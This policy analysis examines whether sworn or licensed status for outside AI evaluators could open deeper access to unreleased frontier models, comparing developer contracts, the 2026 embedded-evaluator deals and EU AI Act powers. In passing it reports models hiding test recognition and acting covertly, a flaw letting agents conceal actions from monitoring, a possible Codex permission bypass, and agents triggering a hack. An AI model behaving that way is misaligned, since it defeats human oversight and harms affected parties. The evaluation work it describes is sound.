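# Accredited Evaluators in Law: Could Sworn or Licensed Status Open Unreleased AI Models to Outside Researchers?

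## What accredited status would mean and why it is considered

Accredited status is a legal standing that a public body grants, with conditions for holding it and grounds for withdrawing it. In artificial intelligence it would go to evaluators, the people and organisations outside a developer who test its models or check its safety practices. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, mostly choose which evaluators see a model before release and bind them by contract. A researcher who wants to study an unreleased model in depth may need to work with its weights, but the developer fears that a copy will leak. A legal duty of secrecy, backed by criminal penalties, might make developers more willing to grant such access, or legislatures more willing to require it.

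Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. They are stored in files that anyone with access can copy. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines and train it further, for instance to remove the refusals its developer built in. An evaluator with black-box access can send inputs to the model and read its outputs, but has no access to the weight files. White-box access lets an evaluator inspect or change the model's internals, including its weights. Grey-box access lies between the two, and might show the evaluator the probability the model gave to each word it produced.

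A developer can close an evaluator's account, but it cannot recall a copied model file, because anyone who has the file can copy it again and run it where the developer can't monitor its use. In February 2023, Meta distributed its language model LLaMA to approved outside researchers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recounts that the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The paper classes the episode as accidental exposure and attributes it to human and technical errors combined with inadequate protections. Approving the recipients was therefore not enough to protect the model.

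But evaluators can do white-box work without being given a copy of the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, describes two ways to arrange this. A developer can offer something close to white-box access through an application programming interface (API), which keeps the weights on its own servers, or it can host evaluators on site in a secure research environment. Casper and colleagues also warned that a ban on sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient to keep a model's parameters secret. A small subset of the weights reveals little, whereas certain other data, such as the weights multiplied by the signals passing through them, may let someone reconstruct the parameters. A duty of secrecy would therefore have to cover what evaluators see and record, as well as any files they could take away.

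### Three levels of access

Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a way of meeting their duties under the EU AI Act. The code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the word. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) proposed three levels of access to fill this gap and matched each to a standard named in the code.

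| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time | Standard in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: queries, the model's written reasoning, versions from different points in training, versions without safety training, safety filters switched off | Minimal: system prompt, intended behaviour, topics in the training data, safeguards in place | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
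| AL2 | Grey-box: AL1 plus word probabilities, control over sampling, further training on the evaluator's own data, responses of the safety filters | Substantial: AL1 plus tool settings and the methods of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
| AL3 | White-box: AL2 plus full access to activations, gradients and safety filters, and further training towards a goal the evaluator sets | Comprehensive: AL2 plus a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, rules on employee access | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

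Activations are the intermediate values a model computes while it processes an input, and gradients show how a small change in each weight would alter the result. Both help an evaluator find behaviour that never appears under ordinary questioning.

Practice lagged well behind this scheme when it appeared in January 2026. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had each been given less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues knew of no case in which outsiders had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They thought developers could already provide AL2 access, using APIs and nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) to contain the remaining risk. If they are right, the case for a new legal status rests mainly on AL3.

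What AL3 includes is somewhat ambiguous. Charnock and colleagues list nothing under it that requires the evaluator to hold the weights. Hurel and colleagues, who adopted the same three levels, include the weights themselves, with permission to read and alter them. They rate reading a model's internals as a high risk for theft. They consider permission to alter the weights the most dangerous form of access, since an intruder could use it to plant a hidden trigger or remove a safeguard.

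### The case for white-box access, and its limits

Apollo Research argues for deeper access because recent models can often tell a test from real use. A model that is capable of deception and recognises a test can behave well until its release, so good results from black-box tests lose much of their value as evidence. Evaluators can look for signs of this in the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, but this only catches cases where that text mentions a possible test.

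Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports figures relevant to both steps. In a joint project with OpenAI, researchers edited the reasoning of the model o3. When they removed passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Anthropic examined the internal states of its model Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken test recognition 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for recognition the model expressed. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to test recognition in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, certain kinds of misaligned behaviour increased somewhat. An outsider who could only send prompts could not have run any of these experiments.

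Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should receive activations by default wherever they can reasonably suspect that the model recognises it is being tested. It also asks for versions of the model in which the developer has reduced that recognition, and for the same access as the developer's own testers unless the developer can show that outsiders do not need it. Apollo Research would benefit from these rules. The rates for unspoken recognition are estimates, because they depend on tools that infer what an internal state represents. The o3 result is harder to dismiss, because the researchers changed the model's reasoning and its behaviour changed too. None of these requests requires the developer to hand over a copy of the weights, and Apollo Research suggests protected and isolated environments for the most sensitive work.

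More access does not always make an audit better. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how deeply the auditor could access the target model, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditor was. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating whether a model treats two groups differently, but access was decisive for catching a developer that passes off the response to one input as the response to another. The auditors also tried to detect lies told by four open language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. The first hidden layer opened to the auditor was the crucial one for this task, and deeper access did not always help with kinds of lie absent from the auditor's training.

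Goyal and colleagues infer that a developer and an auditor could sometimes agree on less access in exchange for more data or computing power. Charnock and colleagues doubt that one form of access can replace another, because some flaws, such as hidden triggers, are very hard to find from outside, however much else the evaluator knows. The experiments do not settle the question for frontier models, because the first two tasks used small classifiers that the researchers had built themselves, and a better-designed auditor might have done better with the same access. The results do suggest that a law should tie the depth of access to the purpose of the test, since an evaluator checking for discrimination may not need the same arrangement as one looking for deception.

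### The template from official statistics

This kind of legal status already exists in official statistics, for example at the US Census Bureau. Outsiders swear or sign a declaration set by statute, see confidential records, and face prosecution if they disclose them. The statute text in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency* includes university researchers among those who may work temporarily on an agency's confidential data under its supervision, and mentions people with "special sworn status" from the Census Bureau. The Census Bureau's *Oath of Non-Disclosure*, addressed to employees, is a lifelong promise to disclose nothing from the records. The University of Michigan's *Disclosure Prevention*, a page from its research data centre, gives the same oath and adds that everyone with access is sworn for life. The maximum penalty is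 five years in prison, a fine of $250,000, or both.

The Census Bureau opens its own records to researchers, but a private developer holds the weights of an unreleased model. Although an oath might reassure the developer, it would not give the evaluator a right of access.

### Parts and forms of the status

A law that created such a status for AI evaluators would have to settle seven questions.

- Who may be admitted? An oath binds a person, while much evaluation is the work of organisations, whose assistants and system administrators may see the same material as the lead researcher.
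- Who admits them? If the developer keeps a veto, it can still turn away the evaluators it finds awkward. A public body could decide instead, but would need enough expertise to judge the applicants.
- What may they see? The law could fix a level of access or leave it to each case. It could also compel an unwilling developer to open its model, a power that EU law gives the European Commission.
- What must they keep secret, and for how long? Weights are an easy case. A researcher's general understanding of how a developer trains its models is harder to define, and they take it with them to the next job.
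- What happens on a breach? An NDA leaves enforcement to the party that signed it. A statutory duty of secrecy applies to everyone who holds the status, whatever contract they signed, and the state can prosecute.
- Which borders does the duty cross? Evaluators travel and may be foreign nationals, and a leaked file can reach any country within minutes.
- What may they disclose all the same? An evaluator who finds a serious danger needs someone they can lawfully tell, and the public needs some account of the result.

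The status could take several forms. Accreditation in the narrow sense certifies that an evaluator meets a standard, but others may do the same work without it. Licensing requires evaluators to get official permission to do the work, or to do it with legal effect. For example, the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would have government-approved bodies assess developers. In an appointment, an authority chooses a particular expert for a particular task, and the mandate ends with the task. Sworn status means that a person formally accepts a legal duty of secrecy and commits a crime by breaching it. A regulator could combine these forms by licensing an organisation, appointing one of its staff to examine a model, and swearing that person in.

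The form of accreditation affects how much risk a developer faces. The threat of losing a licence deters an evaluator who hopes to keep working in the field much more than it deters someone who has been offered a large sum for the model's weights by a rival company or a foreign state.

### Proposals so far

Searches found no published proposal to place AI evaluators under a criminally enforced duty of secrecy, though one may exist. The closest is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which calls for independent auditors to have deep access to developers' confidential information. It recommends a multi-tier accreditation programme, overseen by a non-profit body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, impose fines, or refer serious violations for enforcement. Auditors' duties of confidentiality would be backed by contractual, professional and, "where appropriate",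 legal sanctions. The paper does not specify the legal sanctions, which could include a criminal offence or only a civil fine.

Other writers on evaluator access propose more familiar safeguards. The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, warned in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that outside access can endanger trade secrets and controls against misuse, and it called for vetting, monitoring and limits on what researchers may see. Charnock and colleagues list NDAs, engagement letters and agreed rules for the evaluation as legal safeguards. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, recommend technical, procedural and contractual controls, but no criminal penalties. Sharma (2025) does propose a licensed-style profession, but for the engineers who build AI systems.

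The gap may exist because these papers focus mostly on preventing leaks, and prosecuting someone afterwards does not bring the weights back. A criminal penalty would also do little about a stolen password or an account that someone forgot to close. It would matter most against a person who leaks on purpose, where contracts are weak. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors typically have far less capital than developers. A small evaluation firm could not pay for the loss of a frontier model, whatever damages a court awarded. The employee who copied the weights might never have signed the contract personally, but a sworn duty would bind them directly.

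## How evaluators are bound today: agreements with developers

Today, an evaluator who works with an unreleased model has a contractual duty of confidentiality to the developer. The contract may be a separate nondisclosure agreement or a wider agreement that also covers access, timing and publication. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI used such contracts to bring evaluators into their offices and give them access to internal systems. The terms indicate what developers will and won't allow without a new law.

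### How a nondisclosure agreement works

A contract binds only its parties. An evaluation organisation that signs an NDA usually promises that its staff will also keep the developer's secrets, and has them sign similar terms with the organisation. The developer can also have each researcher sign with it directly, which is easy with a team of six but much harder with a large firm whose administrators and subcontractors may handle the same material. If a researcher who signed nothing with the developer leaks a file, the developer has a contract claim against the organisation, which must then pursue its own employee. The developer has no contract claim against a rival company that receives the file, so it must rely on other law, chiefly trade secret law.

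NDAs tend to define confidential information broadly, as anything non-public that the evaluator sees or hears during the work. Standard exceptions cover information that is already public, that the evaluator already knew or worked out independently, or that it lawfully received from someone else. The definition also limits what the evaluator can publish. According to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, an October 2026 Reuters report in The Indian Express, some existing contracts can bar evaluation firms from publishing confidential information in their reports without the developer's consent. An evaluator under such a clause may be unable to publish the evidence for a finding even when it would not help a thief.

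Normally only the developer can sue if the evaluator breaks the agreement. If the developer learns of a planned disclosure in time, it can ask a court for an injunction, an order that forbids the evaluator to disclose or use the information. US courts generally look for irreparable harm before they grant one, so many NDAs include a clause in which the evaluator concedes that a breach would cause such harm. Anyone who defies the injunction is in contempt of court and risks a fine or jail, so a contract can lead to jail, but only after a judge has ordered a particular person to stop. An injunction works well against a report due out next week but does very little once a model file is on a public network.

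The developer can also claim damages, which compensate it for the loss it can prove. If weights leaked, the loss might be enormous but hard to calculate, because the developer would have to show how much revenue it lost because other people had the model. The parties can fix a sum in advance, but US courts refuse to enforce one that is out of proportion to the likely loss and works as a punishment. Many commercial contracts also cap what either side can owe.

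Finally, the developer can end the work and never invite the evaluator back, without going to court and even if the evaluator has broken no promise. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that assesses the abilities and risks of frontier models, is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. But according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, developers have given it access and tokens, the units in which they meter model use, and METR uses these for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The threat of exclusion protects secrets, but it can also make evaluators more cautious about criticism.

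### From informal testing to embedded evaluators

OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early model versions since it launched GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside assessments of areas including deception, cyberattack skills and the planning of laboratory work. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies as informal pilots, for which the companies provided some non-public access and computing credits. It calls for formal arrangements with commitments on access.

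In July 2026 agents running on OpenAI's models set off a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let in three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. They received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and The Indian Express recounts that METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by their findings. But they acknowledged that, while drafting and editing the report, they had weighed the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. The prospect of losing access had influenced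 the report even though nobody had broken an agreement.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, who work temporarily inside a developer with access close to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee-like access" the same day. Both companies later signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that includes independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work. More than 200 researchers signed a public letter setting out conditions, including independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

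The negotiations that followed were difficult. Two people familiar with them told Reuters that the companies feared evaluators would carry proprietary information to rivals. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having the developer's employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

This risk differs from the theft of weights because evaluators remember what they learn about training methods. An NDA formally covers that knowledge, but a developer would struggle to prove that a rival's later success came from an evaluator's memory. That helps explain why the companies wanted observers and exclusivity as well as a promise of secrecy. Exclusivity for whole organisations would cause problems, since the same few groups work with several developers. METR, for example, had agreements with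 both Anthropic and OpenAI by November.

The two sides also disagreed about publication. In September, Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' sources said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, one source said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic replied that this account did not match all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by firms it had not worked with before. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

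### The METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI

OpenAI had already tried embedded evaluation on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. According to the Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, and worked under escort on OpenAI-issued devices that "never left the premises".

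They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to bypass its security limits and act with the user's full permissions. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. It appeared on 22 October, more than two months after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose those redactions, so readers could not tell how much was missing. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

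The practical rules probably did more to prevent theft than the contract did, because a researcher who has an escort and may not take the device home cannot easily copy a model. The contract mattered most for what the researchers could tell others afterwards, which it tightly restricted.

### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are meant to see that information and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

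NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the team works under binding agreements, with a barrier between it and METR's other staff. The barrier partly addresses the fear of leaks to rivals and leaves the rest of METR free to work elsewhere.

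The exclusion of model architecture, the design that determines how a model's parts fit together, can limit access to weights, because the size and arrangement of the tables of numbers in a weight file reveal much of the architecture. If Anthropic applies the exclusion strictly, METR cannot inspect the weights directly, so even the most generous of the 2026 agreements appears to stop short of full white-box access.

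METR has much more freedom to publish than it had in the OpenAI pilot. Anthropic cannot veto its findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public as long as it does not reveal what they conceal. Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
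- Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.
- The third tier, which METR occupies, adds employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those in the second.

A separate METR study examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether findings depended significantly on the missing material. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the study had begun well before the embedded arrangement. METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified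 tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to withhold.

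McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that an account of what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would also show other developers how to go faster, worsening the risks METR worries about. The argument is plausible, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR could weigh those risks against Anthropic's commercial interest in keeping the details private.

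### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for what it called a first phase. The announcements quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show that the four organisations' tasks and terms differ widely.

Apollo disclosed the most detail. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether the safeguards would detect it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the team will see relevant code, datasets and training results, including available records of the model's reasoning, and can query versions of models saved during training. The access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if providing it is technically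 infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold data merely because it might look bad.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. This is a clear improvement on the summer pilot.

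The rules on interviews are stricter. Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has selected, although it can suggest names. If other employees approach the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. It cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The attestation rule may keep misunderstandings out of print, but together these rules mean that an employee who wants to describe a problem in confidence risks OpenAI finding out.

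METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards) run to date. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access and can sample versions of the model from the run. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR and OpenAI have also reached a preliminary agreement on another test of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will examine the tests OpenAI uses to check models' alignment after training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

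Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and will analyse those of OpenAI's models during training. In January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no case in which outsiders had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Goodfire's agreement allows this kind of work under an ordinary contract, which weakens the claim that white-box access requires a new legal status. However, its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. A developer has more reason to give deep access to someone who is helping to improve its models than to a critic.

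Several researchers objected that these terms fall short of what Altman pledged in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before OpenAI dismissed him, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to retract quietly. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, reported that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams.

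In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees beyond those already approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

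Both descriptions can be true. The assessors may have what they need to test the claims they agreed to test, but lack an employee's chance of coming across a problem nobody had listed. The critics are right that this is not "employee-like access". Mowshowitz agrees that the terms do not meet the pledge, but he welcomes the agreements because nobody was forcing OpenAI to make them. Their voluntary basis is also a legal weakness, since an outside evaluator has no obvious way to enforce a pledge made on social media.

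### Contract and statute compared

A law could change several of these terms, though how much would depend on its wording.

| Question | Contract | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The developer | A public body, if the law gives it the power |
| Who can waive the duty of secrecy? | The developer | Whoever the law names, which may include the developer |
| Who acts on a breach? | The developer, in a civil court | A prosecutor, for a criminal breach |
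| Does the duty bind people who did not sign the contract? | Generally no | Yes, if they hold the status |
| What can a breach cost a small nonprofit and its staff? | Access, and damages up to what they own | Accreditation, and fines or prison for individuals |
| Who controls publication? | The parties, usually with a right of redaction for the developer | The law or a public body, unless the law leaves it to the developer |

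The choice of evaluator affects how credible an evaluation is. Anthropic has published a sensible test of independence, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic both wrote the test and applies it. Before OpenAI named Goodfire as an assessor, it had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire turned the offer down, which is some evidence of independence, but no outside body had to decide whether this history mattered. A legislature would have to take the choice of evaluator away from the developer to change this.

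A developer that can waive a contractual duty can also enforce it selectively. It could overlook a leak that makes its model look good and sue over one that makes it look bad, so two evaluators who did the same thing could face very different consequences. A prosecutor can be selective too, but has less reason to care about the company's reputation. However, a developer that no longer wants a piece of information kept confidential can release the evaluator with a short letter, while a badly drafted statute might require official permission for the same disclosure.

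A statute would bind people who did not sign an agreement, but this would add little for small embedded teams. Anthropic knows all six METR researchers by name and can ask each of them to sign. The advantage of a statute grows with the size of the evaluating organisation and the number of people who maintain its computers.

A harder problem for contracts is that an evaluator may be unable to pay for the harm a leak causes. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million over six months, a large sum for a nonprofit, which it intends to spend on research. The developers it evaluates are seeking valuations in the trillions of dollars, more than ten thousand times as much. A leak would cost a developer only part of its value, but the loss could still far exceed anything METR might pay. Once the likely damages exceed what an evaluator owns, raising them adds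 no deterrence. A prison sentence doesn't depend on wealth, so it could add to the deterrent against a deliberate leak.

Contracts can do more about break-ins, because they can require particular security measures and let the developer inspect them. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to models that were already public, and someone later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes no sensitive information was lost.

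A statute would not automatically settle disputes over what evaluators may publish. Information about how a developer trains its models can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of a risk, so someone has to decide whether secrecy or disclosure prevails. If a law made it a crime to disclose anything a developer marks as confidential, every disputed redaction would carry a threat of prosecution. Evaluators would then be worse off than METR is at Anthropic, where it can at least criticise a redaction openly. To improve on the best contracts of 2026, a statute would need to define what is secret independently of the developer's label or let someone other than the developer review that label.

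Contracts are clearly faster to put in place than laws. METR had access to Anthropic's systems about a month after Amodei's pledge, and no legislature had to agree on what counts as an evaluator. The parties can also correct mistakes quickly. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, but by November Apollo had the right to explain how such redactions affected its conclusions. If the pilot's terms had been law, changing them might have taken years.

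Contracts also let the parties fit the access to the task. A review of a chapter on biological weapons needs different files from an investigation of a training run, and a law would have trouble listing every combination in advance. But the developer can also offer each evaluator different terms, and an evaluator who refuses them has no other way to get access to the model. A legislature could keep much of this flexibility by fixing only the duty of secrecy, the penalties and a minimum right to publish, and leaving the files, dates and working arrangements to a contract.

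## Compelled access in the EU: experts appointed to examine a model

An evaluator working under contract sees only what the developer has agreed to show. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose AI model without the developer's agreement and can appoint outside experts to examine it. The Commission acts through its AI Office, which gained enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which sets more detailed rules, entered into force on 10 August, according to *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a web page from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the AI Act.

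### Two grounds for an evaluation

The current text of the law, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 92*, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model for either of two purposes:

- to check whether the developer is meeting its obligations under the Act, if the information already gathered is insufficient
- to investigate systemic risks at EU level from a model that the Act classes as having such risks

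Systemic risks are risks that arise from the capabilities of the most powerful models and can spread widely, such as threats to public health, security or fundamental rights.

Before evaluating a model for compliance, the Commission must request documents and information from the developer under Article 91. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes an evaluation as a possible escalation if the answers fall short. An investigation of systemic risk doesn't require this step, so the AI Office could in principle start one quickly when a model looks dangerous. In both cases it must first consult the European AI Board, on which the member states are represented, but the Board has no veto.

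### The scientific panel and its alerts

The AI Office can investigate a systemic risk on its own initiative, but Article 92 specifically names one trigger, a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. Article 68 of the Act created this panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office. The European Commission invited applications in June 2025 and announced the appointment of 60 members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

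The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 members. Each country in the EU or the wider European Economic Area (EEA) should have between one and three nationals on it, provided that suitable candidates apply. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries. The Commission's published list shows 49 such members, one more than the minimum of 48. The other 11 include citizens of the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and China.

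Panel members serve in a personal capacity for two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. Most are academics. Members cannot work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The panel still includes people close to the field of outside evaluation, such as Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, and Miles Brundage, the lead author of the proposal to accredit AI auditors.

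Article 90 allows the panel to issue a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for being classed as a systemic risk. An alert must set out its reasons and have the support of a simple majority, or 31 members if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model, order corrective measures or close the alert, but the panel cannot require an evaluation. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the AI Office can delay the start by asking for more information.

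Panel members have no right to inspect a model to gather evidence for an alert. When one of the panel's advisory tasks requires a developer's documents, the member leading that task can ask the AI Office to request them if at least a third of the panel supports the request. The AI Office can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate, or fears a leak. If it agrees, only the lead member and up to two colleagues see the material. An alert about a closed model may therefore have to rest largely on public evidence or on what the AI Office has chosen to share.

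### The decision on access

Before it demands access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing, safeguards and procedures. The dialogue might help the AI Office work out what it needs to see, and it gives the developer a chance to argue that documents would be enough. The developer cannot insist on a dialogue or use one to prevent a later demand.

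The demand must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusal. Article 2 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also requires the decision to specify the technical means, tools and components involved. The Commission may also set minimum standards for speed and capacity. An evaluation can involve many thousands of queries, so without such standards a developer could obstruct it by providing a connection that works but is very slow.

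The regulation lists several kinds of access that the Commission may request:

- access through an API
- "internal access", which the regulation does not define further
- the source code
- the model weights
- the infrastructure on which the developer hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while someone is using the model

The Commission may request all the access that the developer's own employees have, or more. The developer may not impose technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

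On paper, this goes further than any of the 2026 agreements, since the Commission could ask for the weights and for the model architecture, which Anthropic withheld from METR. The regulation also covers everything in AL3, the deepest access level proposed by Charnock and colleagues. However, access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. A demand for the weights would be hard to justify if black-box queries could answer the question. The Commission could also have experts work with the weights on the developer's own servers instead of taking a copy.

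The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging that could track its access, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A developer that could read the experts' queries would learn what they suspect, and might adjust the model or prepare a defence before they finished. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, the draft would have let the Commission require developers to "disable and remove" such logging, while the final text only mentions disabling it.

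The rule on logging weakens security, because logs are also one of the main ways to notice that someone is copying weights. With logging off, the developer would have to rely much more on the Commission's security and the experts' honesty. This is probably the clearest case in current law where an evaluator's legal duty of secrecy would have to replace some of the developer's technical controls. The Commission can reduce the risk by disabling only the records of the experts' queries and keeping alarms on large file transfers. The words "to the extent necessary" seem to support this compromise.

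### How the Commission chooses experts

The AI Office can carry out an evaluation with its own staff. If the Commission wants outside experts, Article 4 of the implementing regulation gives it four ways to find them:

- It can publish an open call and select experts by the criteria in that call.
- It can use a call to build a standing list, then choose people from the list without a further selection procedure.
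- It can directly appoint members of the scientific panel.
- It can hire experts through the EU's ordinary procurement procedures.

Direct appointment from the panel is probably the quickest route in an emergency, at least until a standing list exists. The Commission must first consider whether the appointment would compromise the member's current work for the panel, and if so, it reassigns that work. Procurement suits tasks that need a whole organisation with its own computers and engineers, since panel members serve as individuals.

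Experts must have relevant expertise, be independent of AI developers, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. When judging independence, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has previously evaluated models for the Commission. It must also consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer concerned, or any other developer, over at least the 12 months before the evaluation.

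The 12-month rule is awkward for the organisations with the most experience inside developers. Apollo Research's four-month contract with OpenAI will still count against it in early 2028, even if the Commission is examining another company's model. METR's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI are also contracts, although METR takes no payment. Neither organisation is automatically disqualified, because the regulation requires the Commission to consider such ties but does not prohibit them. But the Commission may have to choose between an expert who knows how these companies work and one with no apparent ties to them.

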